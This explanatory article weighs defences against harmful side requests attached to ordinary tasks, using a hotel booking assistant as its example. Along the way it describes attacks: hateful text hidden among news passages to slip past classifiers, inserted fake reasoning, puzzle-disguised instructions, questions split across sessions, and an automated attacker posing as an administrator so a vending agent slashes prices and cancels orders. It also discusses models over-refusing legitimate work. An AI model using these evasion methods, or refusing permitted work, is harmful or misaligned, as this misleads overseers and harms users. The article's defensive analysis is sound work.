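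The 1% depends on how rare malicious requests are. If one request in 100 were malicious, half of the same check's alarms would be correct. A hotel could therefore run the check only when the assistant is about to open another guest's record. Malicious requests should be much more common there than among routine questions, such as those about breakfast.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

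One reply is that a guardrail can judge what an answer would enable without knowing the user's intent. In the scarf example, the address would let the customer turn up at a stranger's home, whatever the reason for asking. The assistant can withhold the address from everyone and offer to have the hotel post the scarf. An honest customer can then still return the scarf, a stalker doesn't get the address, and both can still book a room.

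*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 along these lines. OpenAI had trained its earlier model o3 to comply or refuse according to the apparent intent of a request. In one example, o3 answered a technical question about setting off fireworks material from a distance but refused a slightly more suspicious wording that asked for identical information.

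The newer method judges whether the reply would meaningfully help someone do harm. During training, each reply gets a reward of

*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is how helpful the reply is and *s* is how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe reply earns nothing, however helpful it is. A safe reply can earn a high reward either by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative.

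In a test on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, GPT-5 answered dual-use prompts safely more often than o3 did, by nine percentage points. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, but safety on dual-use prompts also improved in an experiment that changed only that training. GPT-5's unsafe replies were also milder. On biology prompts, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

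Intent still plays a part in this method. If a user clearly says they want to do harm, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to someone else. This makes sense because a stated purpose is good evidence of intent, even though the lack of one proves very little.

#### Where general answers fail

A high-level answer meant to give only safe information can still reveal too much. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on innocent, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks. On the dual-use versions, a language model judged 58% of high-level answers unsafe, 52% of direct answers, and 19% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task.

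The first two figures show that leaving out the instructions is not enough, because an overview can still reveal which weakness to exploit. Jordan's finding that models almost always explain a topic after refusing to produce usable content is therefore only partly reassuring. The two figures don't show that general answers are more dangerous than direct ones, since models may have given general answers to the riskier questions. Posting the scarf is an example of the third approach because it replaces the request for an address with a different task that meets the honest customer's need.

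The wording of a prompt also still affected whether the reply was safe. Uppaal and colleagues gave each model five paraphrases of every dual-use prompt. All five replies were safe in 53% of cases, all five were unsafe in 21%, and the rest were mixed. These rates are approximate, because the judging model's harm ratings for dual-use replies were further from the human average than a typical person's ratings were.

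Some models could recognise the risk but did not act on it. When the researchers showed a model a prompt it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate, it sometimes chose a limited answer or a refusal. GPT-5.4 did this more often than many others. Since these models could recognise the risk when asked, a separate check on the finished reply might catch such failures.

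#### When the useful part is the dangerous part

Judging the answer works best when the assistant can separate the help from the harm, which it can't do for some dual-use requests. A security tester who has to show that a flaw is real may need a working demonstration, which a criminal could use to break in. If the assistant leaves out the part that works, the tester can't do the job. The parent in Xu and colleagues' survey has a similar problem, because someone could use a list of sites to block to find those sites. But parental-control software would meet the parent's need without the assistant supplying the list, while the tester may have no such substitute.

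An agent's actions can raise the same difficulty. Cancelling another guest's booking is legitimate if the customer made it for a relative, but harmful if the customer is a stranger to the guest. The result in the booking system is the same, so a guardrail that checks only the result can't distinguish the two cases. The hotel's records could resolve this by showing who made the booking. To judge the security tester's request, a provider has to rely on evidence from outside it, such as a verified identity or a client's written permission.

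## Which defences address attached requests

A defence works for the hotel only if the customer still gets the room, so a test should record what happens to both the booking and the harmful request. Most of the tests below record only what happens to the harmful request.

### Judging each part of a message

If a filter scores the booking and the address request separately, the harmless booking can't lower the address request's score. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They asked nine language models to translate 94 hateful texts, each placed among three news passages of 250 to 350 words. A safety classifier first screened the input, either whole or in segments of at most 300 words, and human annotators judged the replies.

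The table shows the percentage of the texts that got a harmful reply from GPT-5.2.

| Classifier in front of the model | Hateful text alone | With news passages, checked whole | With news passages, checked in segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.0 | 95.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0 | 75.5 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0.0 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

Checking the input in segments helped all three classifiers, but the choice of classifier mattered too. The Moderation API let through less when it checked the whole input than Llama Guard 2 did when it checked segments. That comparison favours the Moderation API, because the researchers had selected only texts that it had already flagged.

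This version would not help with the hotel message, since all 30 words would fit in one segment. The filter would have to split the message by task instead of by length. That requires a language model, which adds expense and delays the assistant's start, and the model might miss the address request. Splitting by task would let the program remove the address request and pass on the booking, but removing one part can damage the rest, for example if the customer wants "the room next to hers".

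Chu and colleagues used only harmful texts in this test, so the results give no false positive rate. Judging each part of a text separately usually raises that rate, as the segment tests in *LongGuard* showed.

### Training the model against attacks

Developers can also train the model itself on harmful requests that arrive during ordinary work. The main example is GPT-Red, a model OpenAI built to attack its other models and announced in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacking model trains alongside the models it attacks.

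Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing code, and a place where GPT-Red may insert text. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the defending model to send out private data. It writes an attack, tries it on the defending model, reads the result and revises. A program then checks that the final attack follows the rules and inserts it into the task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defending model earns one if it resists the attack and completes its original task.

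That last condition is useful for side requests because a model that abandons the whole job whenever it sees something suspicious would score lower than one that books the room and ignores the attack.

#### Before and after

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then its newest model. One type of attack inserts text that imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's plan as its own. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of these attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had not been trained against such strong automated attackers.

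The improvement also extended to other attacks. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection as the best model from four months earlier. GPT-Red found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public competition on hijacking agents, compared with 13% for human attackers. When Wallace and colleagues repeated the exercise on GPT-5.6, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded. Because the 84% is a share of scenarios and the 4% is a share of attempts, the drop is smaller than it appears.

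GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it trained against GPT-Red. On types of attack and task that the researchers kept out of training, it resisted about 50% to 89% of attacks. Errors in the tests account for some of the remaining failures.

GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for the whole gain. In a smaller experiment that better isolates the method, models trained against an improving attacker became more robust than models trained against a fixed one.

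#### How much carries over to side requests

OpenAI calls a user's message a "direct prompt injection" if it tries to override instructions from the developer or OpenAI. The hotel customer's request loosely fits this definition, because the system prompt forbids disclosing anything about other guests. Some of the training tasks were similar, such as keeping a PIN secret while the user tries to extract it. GPT-5.6 should therefore be better than GPT-5.1 at keeping the hotel's rule, at least against a customer who uses tricks. This training wouldn't help if the hotel forgot to write the rule.

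Another part of the training is closer to side requests. In one example, a conversation about debugging software turns into a request for help with malware. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on harmful requests of this kind, and the gains above don't cover them. The scoring is also less suitable, because a model could do well by refusing everything. The defending model scores higher the further its reply is from a maximally harmful answer, and the researchers describe no reward for finishing the debugging. Training for side requests would need to combine the two designs, with one score for withholding the address and another for booking the room.

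Researchers also disagree about which attached requests a model should refuse. Wallace and colleagues excluded attacks that only ask the model to translate harmful text the user already has, because the translation gives the user no materially new information. Chu and colleagues count such translations as failures and cite a professional code under which human translators must refuse harmful material. A model trained under Wallace and colleagues' rule would therefore look unsafe in a test that counts these translations as failures.

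This training adds no delay to a customer's message, but it requires a lot of computation by the developer. GPT-Red alone took about as much as the later reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI says that the training did not affect normal capabilities and that it tested for unnecessary refusals, but the announcement includes no figures, so a hotel would have to measure those refusals itself.

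Training against one kind of attack may not help with another. Help Net Security's *AI agents break rules in unexpected ways* reports that researchers at the software company Intuit tested 13 open models on ten simulated jobs with tools and rules. Models that refused general jailbreaks more often were, if anything, slightly worse at following the rules of their job. Itay Hazan, one of the researchers, suggested that heavy training on one kind of safety may weaken another, but called this an assumption. Training on mixed requests would therefore need to include tool use as well as conversation.

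### Doing one part and declining the other

A model can resist an attack by refusing the entire message, but the hotel needs it to handle the two requests separately. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which scores a reply by multiplying its helpfulness by its safety, could encourage the model to do that. The invented scores below show how the reward would work if the grader considered the whole message.

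| Reply to the hotel message | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Books the room and gives the address | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Books the room and declines the address | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Books the room, declines the address and offers to pass on a message | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The reward favours sensible replies, such as booking the room and declining to give the address. But if the grader checked only whether the reply withheld the address, refusing both requests would score just as well. The method's success therefore depends on whether the training includes mixed messages and how the grader scores them. The published gains for GPT-5 were on dual-use requests, so they don't show how it handles a harmful request attached to a separate task.

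A partial answer can also reveal too much. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split harmful projects into harmless-looking questions and put them to eight models. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19.2% of the questions, more than any other model, but fully refused only 1.8%. Another model then combined each model's answers into one result. The results from GPT-5.2's answers were still among the more useful for the harmful goals, so its partial refusals had not withheld enough. In the hotel example, an assistant might decline to give the address but mention the guest's street or confirm a guess about the town.

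A deployer who can't retrain a model can ask for the same behaviour in the system prompt, for example by telling the model to check each request and carry out only the permitted ones. Chu and colleagues tried something similar by telling six older models to check a text for safety before translating it. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated all the hateful texts without this instruction and 27.7% with it. The other five models gave harmful replies less than 5% of the time. The instruction is easy to add, but the policy reminders in OffTopicEval made some models refuse a large share of legitimate questions, so a hotel should test it on ordinary bookings first.

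### Reading the answer with the request

An output check given only the reply can't determine whether an address belongs to the hotel, the customer or a stranger. A classifier that also processes the request can detect that the customer asked where another guest lives and that the reply gives that guest's address. It can also catch harmful answers to requests that looked innocent.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-known system of this kind. They learn from a "constitution", a written description of what the model may and may not help with. The first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate classifiers for the input and the output. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

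*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaced this with classifiers that read the request and answer together, which Anthropic calls an exchange. Running a full classifier on every exchange took a lot of compute, so the final system has two stages. First, a probe scores every exchange using the main model's internal activations. Only exchanges that score above a threshold go to a separate classifier, which uses more compute.

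| Measure | Full classifier on every exchange | Two-stage system |
|---|---|---|
| Added computation, as a share of what the previous generation added | 150% | 3.5% |
| Real users' queries refused | 0.038% | 0.050% |
| Rate at which testers found high-risk weaknesses | 0.00885 | 0.00505 |

The two-stage system was much cheaper to run than the previous generation, and testers found serious weaknesses 43% less often. If the previous generation added 23.7% to running costs, the new system would add about 0.8%. It refuses one query in 2,000. Most of those refusals are probably mistakes because few queries are harmful, which is also why most intent-check alarms are false, but the refusals affect few users.

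A hotel could not expect the same figures. Anthropic designed these classifiers for a few extreme dangers, such as chemical weapons, which rarely come up in ordinary conversation. Hotel guests often discuss addresses, so a classifier for improper disclosure would face many more borderline cases. The hotel would also need its own constitution and training examples. The published rates combine many kinds of attack, so they don't show how often the system misses a harmful answer included among the results of an ordinary task.

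To stop an agent from emailing the address, the classifier would also need to check each tool call before the call runs. If it blocks the finished reply instead, the customer may have a room but no confirmation.

#### Can a weaker model guard a stronger one?

A lightweight filter is usually less capable than the model it protects, so it may miss a request that the model understands. Check Point Research's *PuzzleMask* (2026) reports that small gatekeeper models classified disguised instructions as safe, while a stronger model usually understood and acted on them.

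The objection matters less for the hotel customer, who asks for the address in plain words. A small model can understand that request, so any failure to catch it is more likely due to the surrounding text. A more capable filter that is affected by surrounding text in the same way would miss it too.

A probe partly addresses disguised requests because it reads the activations of the stronger model, which has already processed the message, so it doesn't have to interpret the message independently. Zhao and colleagues built a detector this way, and it caught far more of the persuasive harmful prompts than Llama Guard 3 did. A probe can still fail if the disguise weakens the signal inside the stronger model.

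Checking the answer also helps, because a disguised question may still produce a plain answer. A weak filter that misses a request hidden in a puzzle could still detect a home address in the reply. A determined user could ask for the answer to be encoded too, so this check works better against casual requests than against skilled attackers.

In a two-stage system, the full classifier checks only the exchanges that a smaller one flags, so it can't catch a harmful request that the smaller one misses. The deployer can reduce these misses by setting a low threshold for flagging, since a false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't itself cause a refusal. If running the full classifier on every exchange would add 150% to computation, running it on 2% of them would add only 3%.

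### Checks across a session

Some harmful goals become clear only over several messages. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a filter that reads each prompt independently, and reports that some of the prompts the filter missed were harmless alone but harmful in the context of the conversation.

A session check adds little the first time the hotel customer asks for the address, because the request is already visible. It is more useful if the customer keeps rewriting the message after a refusal. In *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, each harmful request had up to 101 tries, which no hotel needs to allow. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success and the hotel handed the conversation to a person after three, the chance of at least one success would be

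1 − 0.97³ ≈ 0.087

or about 9%, compared with 46% for 20 attempts. This only works if the system notices that the attempts failed and recognises them as versions of the same request. An honest customer whose question keeps triggering a false alarm would also reach the limit, which is a good reason to pass the conversation to a person and not close the account.

#### Finding related requests in other conversations

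A user can also spread requests over several conversations, so that a check covering only the current one misses the rest. Liao and colleagues give the example of someone who asks separately about ticket security features, home printing, photos for online listings and resale websites. Together, these questions could be part of a plan to sell fake concert tickets. An ordinary search for similar text might not connect them because their subjects differ.

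The researchers trained a small model to find past questions that serve the same goal as a new one. A guardrail model then reads the new question alongside those past questions. With Llama-3.1-8B as the guardrail, the system caught 49.5% of the questions from harmful projects when it retrieved one related question and 76.5% when it retrieved five. The share of alarms that were correct fell only from 92.9% to 91.2%. That share would be much lower in real traffic, where harmful projects are far rarer than in the test.

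The search also became less reliable when the researchers mixed the questions with 50,000 messages from real users and added others that were similar but had different goals. Across five search models, the top result belonged to the same project for 88.0–95.7% of questions from innocent projects. For questions from harmful projects, whose users the search is meant to catch, the figure was only 51.3–62.2%.

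The provider also has to keep and search people's past conversations, which raises privacy and consent questions. The extra search takes time. Unrelated questions might look suspicious when the system combines them, and a user with several accounts can avoid the check. Liao and colleagues present their method as a way to decide what needs closer review, not as a complete defence. For the hotel, counting repeated attempts to reach other guests' records would probably be more useful and much less intrusive.

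### Limits on tools, data and actions

All the defences so far depend on how a model reads some text, so different wording can change the result. An access limit instead restricts which records the agent can open, however the request is worded. Suppose the customer logs in before the conversation starts, and the hotel's database lets the agent open only that customer's bookings. If the agent tries to look up the other guest, the database compares the record's owner with the logged-in customer and returns nothing.

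The wording of the request plays no part in that comparison, so the result is the same if the customer adds a friendly explanation, attaches a booking or tries twenty times. The customer might persuade the agent to try, but the agent can't use a permission it doesn't have. Even if the model agrees to both requests, only the booking goes through.

The limit must cover every route to the information. If the assistant can also search the hotel's old emails, it may find the address there. The database must also take the customer's identity from the login, because an assistant that supplies the identity could pass on a customer's false claim to be the other guest.

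Help Net Security's account of the Intuit tests supports putting guardrails on tools as well as on the model. The agents often misused tools, for example by choosing the wrong one, changing its settings or acting without the required privileges. Software can check for many of these mistakes without judging anyone's intentions.

#### The cost of checking actions

Rules on an agent's actions don't have to block much ordinary work. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails for robots in a simulator, with GPT-4o planning their actions. Without a guardrail, malicious instructions led to the harmful outcome 47.74% of the time on average across five kinds of attack. Every guardrail reduced that figure substantially.

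One of them, AgentSpec, enforces written rules while an agent runs. The robots completed 63.76% of safe tasks with it and 64.77% without any guardrail. They completed fewer with the other guardrails, mainly because those blocked more harmless actions. No guardrail was best on every measure of protection, usefulness and speed. The malicious instructions weren't attached to ordinary tasks, so the result is better evidence about how much such rules interfere with safe tasks than about how well they would stop an attached request.

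The hotel's access limit would also block some legitimate requests. A parent who booked a room for an adult child from another account couldn't use the assistant to change the booking. Someone at the front desk would have to handle that and other exceptions.

#### What access limits cannot stop

Limiting what a model can access doesn't stop it from writing harmful text. If the hotel customer asks for an email designed to steal a bank password, the model can write it without opening a record or calling a tool. The model still has to refuse that request, or a check on the reply has to catch it.

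Limits on an agent's access also do not prevent misuse of the access its job requires. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent needed permission to order products, set prices and manage orders. GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

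Removing those permissions would have left the agent unable to run the business. A narrower limit would have helped more, such as software that checks an administrator's identity outside the conversation or rejects any price far below what the item cost. The existing minimum price presumably prevented a price of zero, but it still allowed someone to buy a $100 item for 50 cents.

The hotel has a similar problem with cancellations. If customers sometimes cancel rooms they booked for relatives, the hotel can't simply block the assistant's access to bookings in other people's names. The assistant could instead pause and ask for approval. The approval would have to come from a hotel employee, because the customer making the request would approve it every time.

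If an assistant sent 300 actions a day for approval and each took two minutes, the hotel would need ten hours of staff time a day, and customers would have to wait. The employee would also need to see the customer's request and who owns the booking, because a notice saying only "cancel reservation?" gives too little information to decide well. Reserving approval for unusual or irreversible actions would reduce the work and make it easier to give each case proper attention.

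### Comparing and combining the defences

The defences address different failures, so their figures don't form a ranking.

| Defence | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging parts separately | Ordinary text lowers the filter's score | Harmful replies from GPT-5.2 fell from 75.5% to 3.2% with Llama Guard 3 | More false positives, plus a model to separate the tasks |
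| Training against attacks | The model follows attempts to override its instructions | Resistance to imitation reasoning rose from 5.2% to 95.9% | A very large training run |
| Safe completion | The model does everything or refuses everything | Safer answers to dual-use requests, with no separate result for attached ones | Partial answers may reveal too much |
| Reading the answer with the request | Harm is clear only from the two together | The two-stage system refused 0.05% of real queries, and testers found fewer serious weaknesses | Training examples for each kind of harm |
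| Session checks | The user retries or spreads out the request | Detection rose from 49.5% to 76.5% with more related questions | Privacy, delay and false positives |
| Limits on tools and data | The model agrees to an action it should not take | Follows from the design, if the limit covers every route | Staff must handle legitimate exceptions |
| Approval by staff | The agent misuses access it needs | Not measured in these tests | Waiting and staff time |

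Combining defences helps most when they fail on different messages. Suppose an input filter, the model and an output classifier each miss 20% of side requests. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of these requests get past all three, but if they all miss the same requests, 20% do. The true figure is probably between the two, because wording that misleads one model may mislead another. Adding an access limit is valuable because it fails for other reasons, such as a wrong setting or a tool someone forgot to restrict.

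OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a similar approach to severe cyber and biological harm, with safeguards throughout the steps an attacker would need to complete. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many requests. A hotel has fewer chances to intervene, since the customer needs only one lookup and one reply. But the hotel controls the only database that links the guest's name to her booking and home address, an advantage OpenAI often lacks.
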